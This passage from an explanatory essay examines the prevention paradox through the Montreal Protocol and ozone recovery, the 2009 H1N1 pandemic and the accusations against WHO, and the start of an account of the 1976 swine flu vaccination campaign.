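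Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units. A hundred units is enough ozone overhead to form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. The "hole" is the area with less than 220 units, a threshold that Kovac (2026), in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*, describes as historical.

### What people knew when they acted

The percentages for 1976 to 1984 in this table come from reports by the US National Academy of Sciences. They are estimates of the eventual worldwide ozone loss if CFC emissions stayed roughly constant.

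| Year | Estimate or measurement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% eventual loss | US agencies announce plans to ban CFCs in most aerosol sprays |
| 1978–79 | 16.5% eventual loss (1979 report) | The ban takes effect |
| 1982 | 5–9% eventual loss | The United States has shelved plans for wider limits |
| 1984 | 2–4% eventual loss | None |
| 1985 | Spring ozone at an Antarctic station down by about a third | Vienna Convention promises cooperation but sets no limits |
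| 1987 | Very high chlorine monoxide inside the hole | Montreal Protocol: halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s |
| 1988 | 1.7–3% loss over much of the Northern Hemisphere since 1969 | DuPont, the largest producer, says it will stop making CFCs |
| 1990 | | Governments agree to end CFC use by 2000, with longer for poor countries |

When the United States banned CFC aerosol sprays, which had accounted for about half of its CFC use, nobody had measured any loss of ozone. Estimates of the expected loss then rose and fell as laboratories remeasured the speeds of individual chemical reactions. By 1984 the National Academy's estimate was less than a quarter of what it had been five years earlier, and a critic could have cited it to argue that the aerosol ban had been an overreaction.

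In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that average October ozone at Halley Bay had fallen from around 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 by 1984. NASA's satellite had measured the low values too, but its processing software had flagged them as suspect, and the team was still checking them when the British paper came out. The models behind the low estimates of ozone loss had left out the reactions on cloud particles because nobody knew that they mattered.

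The early warnings about ozone loss came eleven years before scientists discovered the ozone hole. Silva, in a 2025 paper sympathetic to the scientists, mistakenly dates the discovery to the 1970s, which would make the warnings look like a response to visible damage.

In 1987 the cause of the ozone hole was still disputed, and some meteorologists thought a change in the winds could explain it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their case for the treaty. The best evidence was still arriving on 16 September, the day governments signed the Protocol, when a NASA aircraft flying from southern Chile into the Antarctic vortex recorded chlorine monoxide rising steeply just where ozone fell. The wider decline in ozone was firmly established only in March 1988, when a panel of more than a hundred scientists finished correcting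 the records of ground stations one by one. Nobody had then shown that ozone loss had made anyone ill, and it would be very hard to show even now, because skin cancer depends so much on how people behave in the sun.

So the first controls came well ahead of any measured harm. There were good reasons for that.

Chemists could test each reaction in the mechanism in a laboratory, and by 1976 balloon-borne instruments had found chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, where it had to be if the theory was right.

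Fix on failure would also have worked unusually badly here, because the ozone layer would have taken decades to recover. CFC-12, the main refrigerant, lasts about 100 years on average, so if all emissions stopped, the share still in the air after *t* years would be about e^(−t/100). Half would remain after 69 years. Ozone also varies so much with the weather that a worldwide loss of a few percent takes years to detect. By the time anybody was certain of it, several more decades of loss would have been unavoidable.

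The precaution also looked cheap. Pump sprays and other propellants could replace CFCs in most cans, often at a lower price. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by averting skin cancer deaths over the following century or more. Under the cost-loss rule, the Protocol was worth joining if the chance that the theory was right exceeded 21/3,575, or about 0.6%. The benefit figure depends heavily on how one values deaths in the distant future, but even if it was ten times too high, the threshold would be only about 6%. The EPA published these numbers after the United States had signed, but President Reagan's economic advisers had reached a similar conclusion beforehand, disagreeing with officials who thought hats and sunglasses might be enough protection.

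The Protocol's success depended on evidence of damage as well as foresight, although the story is sometimes told as foresight alone. Acting as a precaution, governments agreed to the treaty several years earlier than they would have if they had waited for proof, but halving the use of CFCs would not have saved the ozone layer. The gases last so long that they keep building up until emissions fall to the slow rate at which the atmosphere destroys them, and the EPA calculated that this would take a cut of about 85%. The Protocol required governments to review the limits as the science developed, and the Antarctic measurements and the 1988 panel persuaded them to move to a complete phase-out.

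### The world avoided

There is only one ozone layer, so researchers have to use models to estimate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol, but they have been able to check many of the steps in those estimates.

Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published the best-known simulation in 2009. Their model calculated chemistry, sunlight and winds together, so that ozone loss could cool the stratosphere and the cooling could change the chemistry. They assumed that, without regulation, production of ozone-depleting substances would grow by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The Antarctic ozone hole came to last all year. In the 2050s the air over the tropics became cold enough for the cloud chemistry that destroys ozone over Antarctica, and ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere fell almost to zero. By 2060, summer levels of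 skin-burning ultraviolet light had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

A 67% loss of ozone would leave a world average of around 100 Dobson units. The lowest reading at the South Pole in 2026 was similar, at 105.

In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Paul Young and colleagues estimated what this would have done to plants. They fed the ultraviolet light and climate from a similar scenario of uncontrolled CFC growth into a model of vegetation and soils. Ultraviolet light stunts many plants, and stunted plants take up less carbon dioxide. In the simulation, plants and soils held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the last two decades of this century than in a world with the treaty. That added 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air, and 0.5 to 1.0 °C of warming. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and their direct effect added about another 1.7 °C.

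The models and chemistry behind these numbers are well tested. Modellers run the same program with actual emissions and compare the result with the satellite record, including the size and timing of the hole. Researchers have also checked whether ozone loss shrinks as chlorine falls. Susan Strahan and Anne Douglass of NASA used satellite measurements of hydrogen chloride, taken inside the vortex at the end of the season, when nearly all the chlorine is in that form. In 2018 they reported that chlorine was falling by about 0.8% a year and that winter ozone loss had shrunk by about 20% between 2005 and 2016, roughly as the models predicted.

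The projections for later decades are less certain. Nobody has observed a tropical stratosphere cold enough for the collapse that Newman's model produced, and field experiments on plants have mostly used far smaller increases in ultraviolet light than Young's scenario contains. A bigger problem is the assumption that production would keep growing by 3% a year, which multiplies it about fourteenfold in ninety years. It is hard to imagine people making fourteen times as much of these gases while the hole spread over inhabited countries and sunburn became dangerous within minutes. Someone would have acted by the 2020s, if not sooner. The 67% figure is a sound estimate of what unlimited CFCs would do, but it overstates what the 1987 treaty itself averted, because the more likely alternative was a later treaty and a more depleted ozone layer.

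A shorter simulation avoids most of these problems. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) used the actual weather and changed only the chemicals. They found that without the Protocol the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, ozone loss over the northern mid-latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15%, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold winter of 2011. A sceptic would find these figures harder to dismiss than those from longer simulations, because they concern years that have already passed and conditions close to those that scientists have measured.

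### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Governments have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. Levels of these substances in the atmosphere are falling much more slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared.

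According to WMO (2026), the 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its mass deficit, the weight of ozone needed to bring the hole up to the 220-unit threshold, peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October and peaked at 27.1 million, about 90% of the record set in September 2000.

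The amount of chlorine barely changed between the two years, but the weather did. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the hole with NASA, explains that the large waves of air that usually disturb the vortex were weak in August and September, so more of the stratosphere stayed cold enough for the clouds to form. Newman estimated that the same weather with the chemical levels of 2000 would have made the hole up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger. Weak waves also left ozone over much of the northern hemisphere up to 30 Dobson units below the 1998–2008 average in 2025, according to Steinbrecht (2026). A single year's ozone measurements are therefore poor evidence of whether the treaty has worked.

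The 2022 international assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates may soon change, because scientists have completed an executive summary of the next assessment, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of the year.

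Ozone recovery might be delayed partly by a gap in the Montreal Protocol, which exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% now escapes. At current rates, this would delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) gives that date alongside the official 2040, which makes the delay look like more than thirty years. But the 2073 date is probably based on the chlorine and bromine left in the air, and the 2040 date on the ozone itself, which should recover sooner.

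There has also been cheating, which scientists detected only because they were measuring the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again within a few years.

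### Claims that the threat was invented

The first people to dismiss the warning had a financial interest in doing so. In 1975 the chairman of DuPont, which made CFCs, reportedly called the theory "a science fiction tale". But the forecast was still untested at the time, and DuPont changed its position after the 1988 panel reported.

A different kind of denial spread in the early 1990s, after scientists had gathered the evidence. Dixy Lee Ray, a former governor of Washington State, and Rogelio Maduro, co-author of *The Holes in the Ozone Scare*, argued that volcanoes and sea salt put far more chlorine into the air than industry did. The radio host Rush Limbaugh repeated the argument to a much larger audience. At a US House committee hearing in September 1995, Republican members questioned the science and proposed to delay or repeal the phase-out. A few weeks later Molina and Rowland shared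 the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, who had worked on other reactions that destroy ozone.

In July 2022, the right-wing American commentator Matt Walsh asked his Twitter followers if they remembered being told for years to panic about the ozone hole, until everyone suddenly stopped talking about it. He said acid rain had also been used to scare schoolchildren. LADbible reported that the post drew tens of thousands of likes, retweets and replies. Derek Thompson, then a writer at *The Atlantic*, pointed out in a reply that countries had believed the scientists and cut the use of CFCs by 99.7%.

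Walsh's post is a very clear example of the prevention paradox. His only evidence is that people stopped worrying, but they stopped because governments had dealt with the cause. Scientists kept worrying, and they still publish the size of the ozone hole every year.

Steve Milloy, a long-standing critic of environmental regulation, made a more elaborate argument the same month. A paper by the physicist Qing-Bin Lu had announced a much larger ozone hole over the tropics, dating from the 1980s. Milloy reasoned that if this huge hole had harmed nobody, there had been no need for a treaty about the smaller one over Antarctica. Black Dot Research's *Ozone depletion is a hoax?* traces the claim to Lu's paper. But Lu used "hole" to mean a percentage loss of ozone in the lower stratosphere, where the tropics never had much. People living there came to no harm because, unlike in the Antarctic, the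 total ozone overhead, which determines how much ultraviolet light reaches the ground, has changed little.

Volcanoes do not explain the chlorine in the stratosphere. Most volcanic chlorine dissolves in water and rains out before it can get that high, and so does sea salt. CFCs also contain fluorine, and when they break up they leave hydrogen fluoride, which has no large natural source in the stratosphere. Satellites have found it there in about the quantity that CFCs should produce. In the 1950s the British physicist Gordon Dobson found that spring ozone at Halley Bay was lower than in the Arctic, at around 300 units. Some sceptics say he had already found the hole, but 300 units was the normal level from which ozone later fell. Others suspect DuPont of inventing the scare because its patents on Freon, its brand of CFCs, were running out, but the original patents had expired decades earlier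 and DuPont spent the intervening years resisting controls.

Pollsters have rarely asked about these views, so their popularity is hard to judge. Likes and replies are a bad guide, since many people shared Walsh's post to mock it. The view has almost no following among governments. Every country has ratified the Protocol, and the US Senate approved it in 1988 by 83 votes to none. In September 2022, two months after Walsh's post, the Senate approved an amendment to the treaty by 69 to 27. A vague impression that the ozone problem went away by itself is probably much more common than the belief that it was a hoax.

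### What the substitutes cost

Phasing out CFCs generally cost less than forecast. Hart Hodges compared the estimates in 1997 for the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American research group. In 1988 the EPA expected a 50% cut in CFCs over ten years to cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the estimate had fallen to $2.45, even though the goal was now a complete phase-out by 1996, which should have been harder. Carmakers said in 1993 that new air conditioners would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car. By 1997 the increase was $40 to $400.

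The forecasters had mostly estimated the cost of chemicals they expected to replace CFCs one for one, but many firms found they needed no replacement. The electronics industry used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards after soldering, and engineers developed soldering methods that made the cleaning unnecessary. The Canadian company Northern Telecom spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million. Successes like this are retold more often than other cases, and the average result would be less favorable, but nothing like the feared disruption to refrigeration occurred.

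Some of the last steps were poor value. Asthma inhalers used tiny quantities of CFCs, so banning them must have done almost nothing for the ozone layer. The United States banned the common albuterol type at the end of 2008, when the replacements were under patent. Anupam Jena and colleagues (2015) found that the average amount insured patients paid per prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban. Rich countries also still pay poorer ones to make the change, through a fund that governments agreed in November 2026 to replenish with $695 million for the next three years. That is a small sum spread over the world, and nearly half of it was carried over from earlier budgets.

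Hardly anyone had counted the largest drawback of replacing CFCs, which was the warming caused by their substitutes. Industry first switched to compounds that did less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and demand for cooling keeps growing. In 2016, at Kigali in Rwanda, governments amended the Protocol to phase down HFCs, and the US Senate approved the amendment in 2022. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. Without it, HFCs would have offset part of the climate benefit of eliminating CFCs.

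## The 2009 swine flu pandemic and the charge of overreaction

When a new influenza virus appeared in Mexico in the spring of 2009, governments had only weeks to decide whether to order vaccine for most of their people, whereas thirteen years had passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. The virus spread worldwide, as experts expected, but killed far fewer people than many of them had feared. By the following winter, European politicians were accusing the World Health Organization (WHO) of scaring governments into wasting public money.

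### From La Gloria to Phase 6

In February and March 2009, Mexican health officials noticed outbreaks of flu-like illness when the flu season should have been ending. By 6 April, 444 of the roughly 2,600 people in La Gloria, a pig-farming community in Veracruz, had fallen ill. Two children in southern California also caught an unfamiliar flu, and both recovered. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found that the Mexican patients and the Californian children had the same virus, a new H1N1 strain that came from pigs.

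The fullest account of the weeks that followed is WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). An outside committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, wrote the report. Fineberg had co-written a critical study of the 1976 US swine flu vaccination campaign.

WHO used a six-phase scale to tell governments how close a pandemic was. It declared an international emergency on 25 April and moved to Phase 4 two days later. On 29 April it moved to Phase 5, because the virus was passing between people in two countries in the same region. Phase 6, a pandemic, required sustained outbreaks in a second region. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, declared Phase 6 on 11 June, when 74 countries and territories had confirmed cases.

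WHO deliberately left severity out of the scale. Experts at WHO meetings in 2008 had pointed out that the same virus could do very different damage in different countries and at different times, and that figures from the first countries affected would be unreliable. The United States had a five-point severity index based on the share of patients who died, but WHO decided against a fixed global one. Spread was easier to establish, and a government that waited to learn how deadly the virus was would lose time it needed to obtain vaccine. WHO planned to describe severity separately, and on 11 June Chan called the pandemic "moderate", a term WHO had not defined.

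Many people missed the distinction. For years, governments had planned mainly for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. They therefore expected a pandemic to be catastrophic, and prepared for that when WHO announced one.

### Why the virus first looked so deadly

By 24 April, Mexico had reported nearly 1,000 cases, most of them unconfirmed, and 59 deaths. If those figures were complete, about 6% of patients had died. By 18 May, WHO had counted 3,103 confirmed cases and 68 deaths in Mexico, and 5,123 confirmed cases and five deaths in the United States. The death rate among confirmed cases was 2.2% in Mexico and 0.1% in the United States.

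Most of this gap probably came from how doctors found cases. In Mexico they began with people who had severe pneumonia, while American laboratories were soon testing people with ordinary flu symptoms. People who recover at home without seeing a doctor are never counted, so the deaths are divided by too few cases.

Hospital figures were hard to interpret too. Mexico at first admitted every case to stop the virus from spreading, and some countries admitted every pregnant woman who caught it, so a high admission rate did not mean that most patients were very ill. But the worst cases were alarming regardless of admissions policy. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals up to 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. An unusual number of the patients were young.

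In a May 2009 paper in *Science*, Christophe Fraser of Imperial College London and colleagues tried to correct for the missing mild cases. They estimated that about 23,000 people in Mexico had caught the virus by late April and that about 0.4% of them had died (range 0.3% to 1.8%). In July the British government published a worst-case planning scenario in which 30% of the population fell ill and 0.35% of those people died, or about 65,000 deaths in a country of 61 million.

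By December there was much better evidence. Liam Donaldson, England's chief medical officer, and colleagues estimated that the virus had killed about 26 of every 100,000 people in England who fell ill with it, or 0.026%. This was about a fifteenth of Fraser's central estimate. Mexico did have one of the higher death rates in the world, which explains some of the difference, but nobody could have known in May how much.

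### The accusation

In December 2009, Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, introduced a motion called "Faked pandemics" in the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member countries. The assembly asked Paul Flynn, a British Labour MP, to investigate.

Flynn (2010), in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, concluded that WHO had vastly overrated the danger, and that governments had wasted large sums and frightened people without good reason. He thought drug companies might have influenced the declaration, though he did not go so far as to say they had bought it. Several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" for vaccine that would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic (Phase 6), so the manufacturers stood to gain. WHO had also kept secret the names of the experts on the Emergency Committee, which advised Chan.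 Flynn was blunter in PharmaTimes' *Pharma slammed over "the pandemic that never was"* (2010), where he called the outbreak "a pandemic that never really was".

The assembly approved his resolution by 60 votes to one, with one abstention, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO flu misconduct debate polarising as independent review advances* (2010). The assembly had more than 300 members, so most did not vote.

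The week Flynn's report appeared, the BMJ, a British medical journal, published an investigation of WHO's earlier advisers, *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010). It reported that scientists who helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from it, and that WHO had never disclosed this. CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* names three of them. One, Fred Hayden, wrote the section on antiviral drugs in the 2004 guidance and told the BMJ about payments from Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu.

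France was Flynn's best example of waste. It ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, then cancelled 50 million. By March 2010 it had vaccinated only 5.7 million people, and 25 million doses remained in storage, due to expire by the end of the year. The final bill for vaccine was €365 million, or €64 for each person vaccinated. France had recorded 312 deaths from swine flu by April.

In Britain, only about a tenth of the population had received the vaccine by December 2009. The government later renegotiated its contract with GlaxoSmithKline, the main supplier, but still had to take about 35 million doses. British officials' worst case was 65,000 deaths, which Flynn described as what they expected. They cut it to 19,000 by September and to 1,000 in October, and the country eventually counted 457 deaths. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response for the government in 2010, put its total cost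 at about £1.2 billion but judged it proportionate.

*Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, an editorial in the BMJ, cites an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that vaccine manufacturers made $7 billion to $10 billion in profit from the pandemic vaccines. This figure is probably sales rather than profit. Sanofi-Aventis, one of the largest manufacturers, made a profit of €7.8 billion that year from all its medicines and vaccines.

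### What the review committee found

Fineberg's committee answered that critics should judge WHO by what it knew at the time. Countries had to order vaccine by the middle of 2009, when the severity was still very uncertain. In August, advisers to the American president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States. The actual number was about 12,000.

The committee searched WHO's internal documents and interviewed staff, advisers and drug companies, and found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced any decision. It also pointed out that WHO had delayed Phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. Flynn's own account supports this, since he reports that China, Britain, Japan and a dozen other governments had urged WHO to be cautious about declaring a pandemic. An agency trying to trigger vaccine contracts would have had good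 reason to declare one sooner.

The argument over the definition of a pandemic is more evenly balanced. On 4 May 2009, without telling anybody, WHO removed from a page on its website the description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Wodarg claimed that WHO could declare the pandemic only because it had changed the definition. The committee replied that severity had never been a formal requirement, and that work on the new guidance, published on 25 April, had begun before the virus appeared.

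The second point is convincing, but the first is too generous. WHO said in its 1999 plan that it would declare a pandemic once a virus had spread between countries and looked likely to cause "serious morbidity and mortality" in some part of the population. Most readers would take that wording as a requirement for severity. But the 2009 virus would probably have met the requirement, because it was already causing severe illness in young adults and pregnant women. So the change looked bad but probably didn't affect the decision to declare a pandemic.

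The committee criticised WHO for much else:

- It had no consistent way to measure or describe severity.
- It hid the names of the Emergency Committee until August 2010. Five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest, which WHO judged too minor to exclude them.
- It consulted only some of the committee before moving to Phase 5.
- It stopped holding regular press conferences after declaring Phase 6, just when people needed an explanation.
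- It delivered 78 million doses of donated vaccine to 77 countries, but often late.

So Flynn was largely right about secrecy, though the committee rejected his suspicions about motive. In *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*, the science journalist Declan Butler went further in WHO's defence, writing of the supposed scandal that "nothing could be further from the truth". His defence overlooks the undisclosed payments, which WHO should have published whether or not they affected the advice. Influence is also hard to rule out by searching for documents, because an expert who has worked with drug companies for years may sincerely come to share their view of what a pandemic requires.

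WHO had appointed the review committee, and John Mackenzie, who chaired the Emergency Committee, was at first one of the members reviewing his own advice. He later resigned from the review after Flynn objected. The review committee also did not examine whether the response had been worth its cost, which was half of Flynn's complaint. Flynn did not change his mind about the advisers when WHO finally published their names, telling PACE (2010), the assembly's news service, that "regrettably, they got it wrong".

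### How many people died

WHO received reports of about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths. Critics often cited this number, but it is far below the actual toll because many people died without being tested, and others died of a bacterial infection or a heart attack after the virus had cleared from their bodies.

Researchers have estimated the full death toll in two ways. *Estimated global mortality associated with the first 12 months of 2009 pandemic* (Dawood, Iuliano and colleagues, 2012) starts from the share of people who fell ill in 12 countries and the share of patients who died in five rich ones, then adjusts the death rate upwards for regions where people are generally more likely to die of chest infections. *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2013) uses death records from 20 countries with about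 35% of the world's population. It estimates how many respiratory deaths there were above the normal seasonal level while the virus was circulating, and projects the results to other countries.

| Source | What it counts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to WHO | Laboratory-confirmed deaths to August 2010 | About 18,500 |
| Simonsen and colleagues | Respiratory deaths, April to December 2009 | 123,000–203,000 |
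| Dawood and colleagues | Respiratory deaths, first 12 months | 201,200 (105,700–395,600) |
| Dawood and colleagues | Respiratory and cardiovascular deaths, first 12 months | 284,500 (151,700–575,400) |

The two studies' estimates are fairly close for the world total, but differ more on where people died. Dawood and colleagues placed 51% of the deaths in southeast Asia and Africa, which have 38% of the world's people. That result depends heavily on their adjustment, because they had no death rates from patients in either region. Simonsen and colleagues found the highest rates in Central and South America, but they had detailed records from only one African country and none from WHO's South-East Asia region.

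Simonsen and colleagues estimated that ordinary flu causes 148,000 to 249,000 respiratory deaths in a season. By that measure 2009 was an average year, but people under 65 made up 62% to 85% of the deaths, compared with 19% in ordinary seasons. CDC (2012) calculated that the pandemic took three times as many years of life as the same number of deaths would in a typical season. In the United States, the risk of death was seven times the usual seasonal level for children and 12 times for adults of working age.

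*Influenza-attributable deaths in south-eastern France (1999 to 2010)* describes the same pattern in Vienna, where flu killed fewer people overall than in earlier seasons but more people under about 34. Someone who looked only at the total would miss the increase among younger people.

The risk of dying depended almost as much on location as on age. Flynn was judging the pandemic from one of the places where it did the least harm. Argentina and Mexico lost about five people per 100,000 to respiratory illness, while Spain, France and Germany averaged 0.3.

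### Did precaution keep the toll down?

If prevention kept the toll modest, the precautions must have stopped many infections or saved many patients. Vaccination is the obvious precaution to consider, but the vaccine came late. In the southern hemisphere, the main wave struck in winter, around July and August, before any vaccine was available. The timing was only a little better in northern countries.

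| Country | Vaccination began | Autumn wave peaked |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 October | Second half of October |
| Britain | 21 October | Around the end of October |
| France | 20 October for hospital staff, 12 November for the public | Around the start of December |

Vaccinated people also need about two weeks to build up protection. Simonsen and colleagues left the vaccine off their list of possible reasons for the differences between countries because it arrived too late to matter in 2009. Rebekah Borse and colleagues at the CDC estimated in 2013 that the American programme had prevented 200 to 500 deaths. About 12,500 people died in the United States, so by that estimate the vaccine lowered deaths by only 2% to 4%.

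Poland's government bought no vaccine, so the country can be compared with those that vaccinated. Its health minister, Ewa Kopacz, refused because the manufacturers wanted the government to accept liability for side effects and charged two to three times the price of seasonal vaccine. Poland counted about 180 deaths among 38 million people and France 312 among 65 million, or roughly 0.5 per 100,000 in each country. The comparison is rough because testing differed, and France vaccinated too few people for its programme to have had much effect. Sweden vaccinated about 60% of its population and counted about 0.3 deaths per 100,000. Even if vaccine explains the whole difference from Poland, it saved about two people per million.

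Other measures may have helped more. In 2011, Gerardo Chowell and colleagues estimated that closing schools and other public places in Mexico had cut transmission by about a third in spring 2009. Such closures mostly delay infections unless they continue until a vaccine is ready. The precautions did not contain the virus. In 2013, Maria Van Kerkhove and colleagues used blood samples from 19 countries to estimate that about 24% of people had caught it during the first year.

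Antiviral drugs could have saved people after they were infected. In a 2014 study of about 29,000 hospital patients, which Roche funded, Stella Muthuri and colleagues found that those who received the drugs within two days of falling ill were about half as likely to die as those who received none. Patients were not randomly assigned to treatment, so doctors may have treated the two groups differently in other ways. Even if the drugs had halved deaths everywhere, which was impossible because poor countries had very little of them, Dawood's central estimate would imply about 570,000 deaths without them. The 1968 pandemic killed around a million people when the world's population was about half as large.

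So the toll was modest mainly because the virus was mild. It infected a great many people but killed very few of them. Older people, who usually account for most flu deaths, had some immunity, probably because they had met related H1N1 viruses when they were young. The virus also did not mutate into a deadlier form or become widely resistant to Tamiflu, which Chan attributed to "pure good luck".

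The prevention paradox is therefore a poor defence of the 2009 response. Because the precautions did so little, the outcome is good evidence of how dangerous the virus was, and critics were entitled to use it. Uncertainty is a much better defence. Keiji Fukuda, who led WHO's work on the pandemic, told Flynn that he would rather see a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine than a severe one with too little.

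The cost-loss rule shows how likely a severe pandemic had to be for France's vaccine purchase to make sense. France has about as many people as Britain, so the British worst case would have meant roughly 65,000 deaths there too. If vaccine arriving in the autumn prevented a tenth of those deaths, and each death prevented was worth €1 million, it would have averted a loss of €6.5 billion. The final bill of €365 million was worth paying if the chance of a pandemic that bad was above 365/6,500, or about 6%. Without the cancellations, both the bill and the threshold would have roughly doubled, putting the threshold at about 12%. In June 2009, when Fraser's estimate was the best available, a 12% chance would not have seemed unreasonably high.

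By September, New Zealand had come through its winter with few deaths. Klaus Stöhr, who had run WHO's pandemic planning until 2007, complained to the press that WHO had been slow to learn from the southern hemisphere. Governments could have cancelled orders sooner, particularly after trials showed that most people needed only one dose, not the two they had planned for. That alone made about half of France's order unnecessary. Any overreaction lay less in placing the orders than in signing contracts that were hard to reduce and in taking so long to tell the public that the danger had receded.

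### The cost of one vaccine

In August 2010, doctors in Sweden and Finland reported that children were developing narcolepsy after receiving Pandemrix, GSK's vaccine. Narcolepsy is an incurable disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day, and many patients also lose control of their muscles when they laugh or get excited.

In a 2012 study of Finns aged 4 to 19, Hanna Nohynek and colleagues found that narcolepsy was almost 13 times as common among the vaccinated as among the unvaccinated, with about one extra case for every 16,000 people vaccinated. In England, Elizabeth Miller and colleagues found a similar increase in relative risk but estimated one extra case per 52,000 to 57,500 doses. By January 2015, European regulators had received more than 1,300 reports of narcolepsy after Pandemrix, from about 30 million people vaccinated. Much of the increase was real, although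 some of these people would have developed narcolepsy anyway, and publicity probably led doctors to diagnose cases they would otherwise have missed.

In hindsight, the vaccine's risks seem to have outweighed its benefits for healthy children. The pandemic killed about six of every million children in England, while the Finnish figure implies about 60 extra cases of narcolepsy per million children vaccinated. Narcolepsy is not as bad as death, though, and some children were at much higher risk from flu than others. If the virus had been as deadly as the first estimates suggested, the vaccine would have prevented far more harm than it caused. Kopacz had cited safety when she refused the vaccine, but nobody had yet linked it to narcolepsy.

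The side effect also made vaccination harder to defend, because the people who developed narcolepsy could describe what had happened to them, while no one could identify the few hundred Americans whom vaccination had saved.

### France's missing masks

In 2010 France had a national stockpile of about a billion surgical masks and 600 million FFP2 masks, which fit closely and filter the air the wearer breathes in. In early 2020, when Covid-19 arrived, it had about 150 million surgical masks and no FFP2 masks. Nurses and family doctors had to work without proper protection.

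Many people blamed the ridicule of 2009. Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister who had ordered the vaccine and added to the mask stocks, had been mocked across the country, but in 2020 the press said she had been right. The explanation fits the FFP2 masks reasonably well. In 2011, while the controversy was still recent, health authorities decided not to replace all the masks as they expired, partly to save money on purchase and storage. In 2013 the government made employers, including hospitals, responsible for supplying FFP2 masks to their own staff, and few of them built up large stocks.

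This explanation fits the surgical masks much less well. France still had more than 700 million of them at the end of 2017, and about two thirds of the decline came in the next two years. Tests in 2018 had found that most of the old masks no longer met the required standard. In December 2020 a French Senate inquiry mainly blamed Jérôme Salomon, the director-general of health, who had ordered at most 100 million replacements although an expert group had estimated that a severe pandemic would require about a billion. The senators also found that he had pressed for changes to the experts' report before it was published. The decision they criticized came nine years after the swine flu, and its connection with the earlier mockery is indirect at best.

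The United States government faced much less ridicule over swine flu than the French government did, yet it also failed to rebuild its mask supply. Its national stockpile distributed about 85 million N95 masks, the American equivalent of the FFP2, during the 2009 pandemic and never replaced most of them, because Congress provided too little money and officials gave other supplies priority. Criticism of the 2009 response probably made it easier for French officials to economise on masks, but the American case suggests they might well have done so anyway.

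## Two biological warnings with no disaster after them, 1976 and 2008

In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu pandemic that never came. In December 2008 a commission set up by Congress judged that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction within five years, and that a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. No biological or nuclear attack with mass casualties followed. The prevention paradox does not explain either outcome well, because precautions played no part in the first and probably only a small part in the second.

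### From Fort Dix to 40 million injections

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began falling ill with flu. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the CDC identified a swine flu virus in samples from four of the men, including the one who died. Blood tests later suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, so it was passing from person to person.

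Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and that hardly anyone under 50 would be immune. Many also thought that flu pandemics occurred roughly once a decade, and the last had been in 1968. But by March, searches elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad had found no other outbreak.

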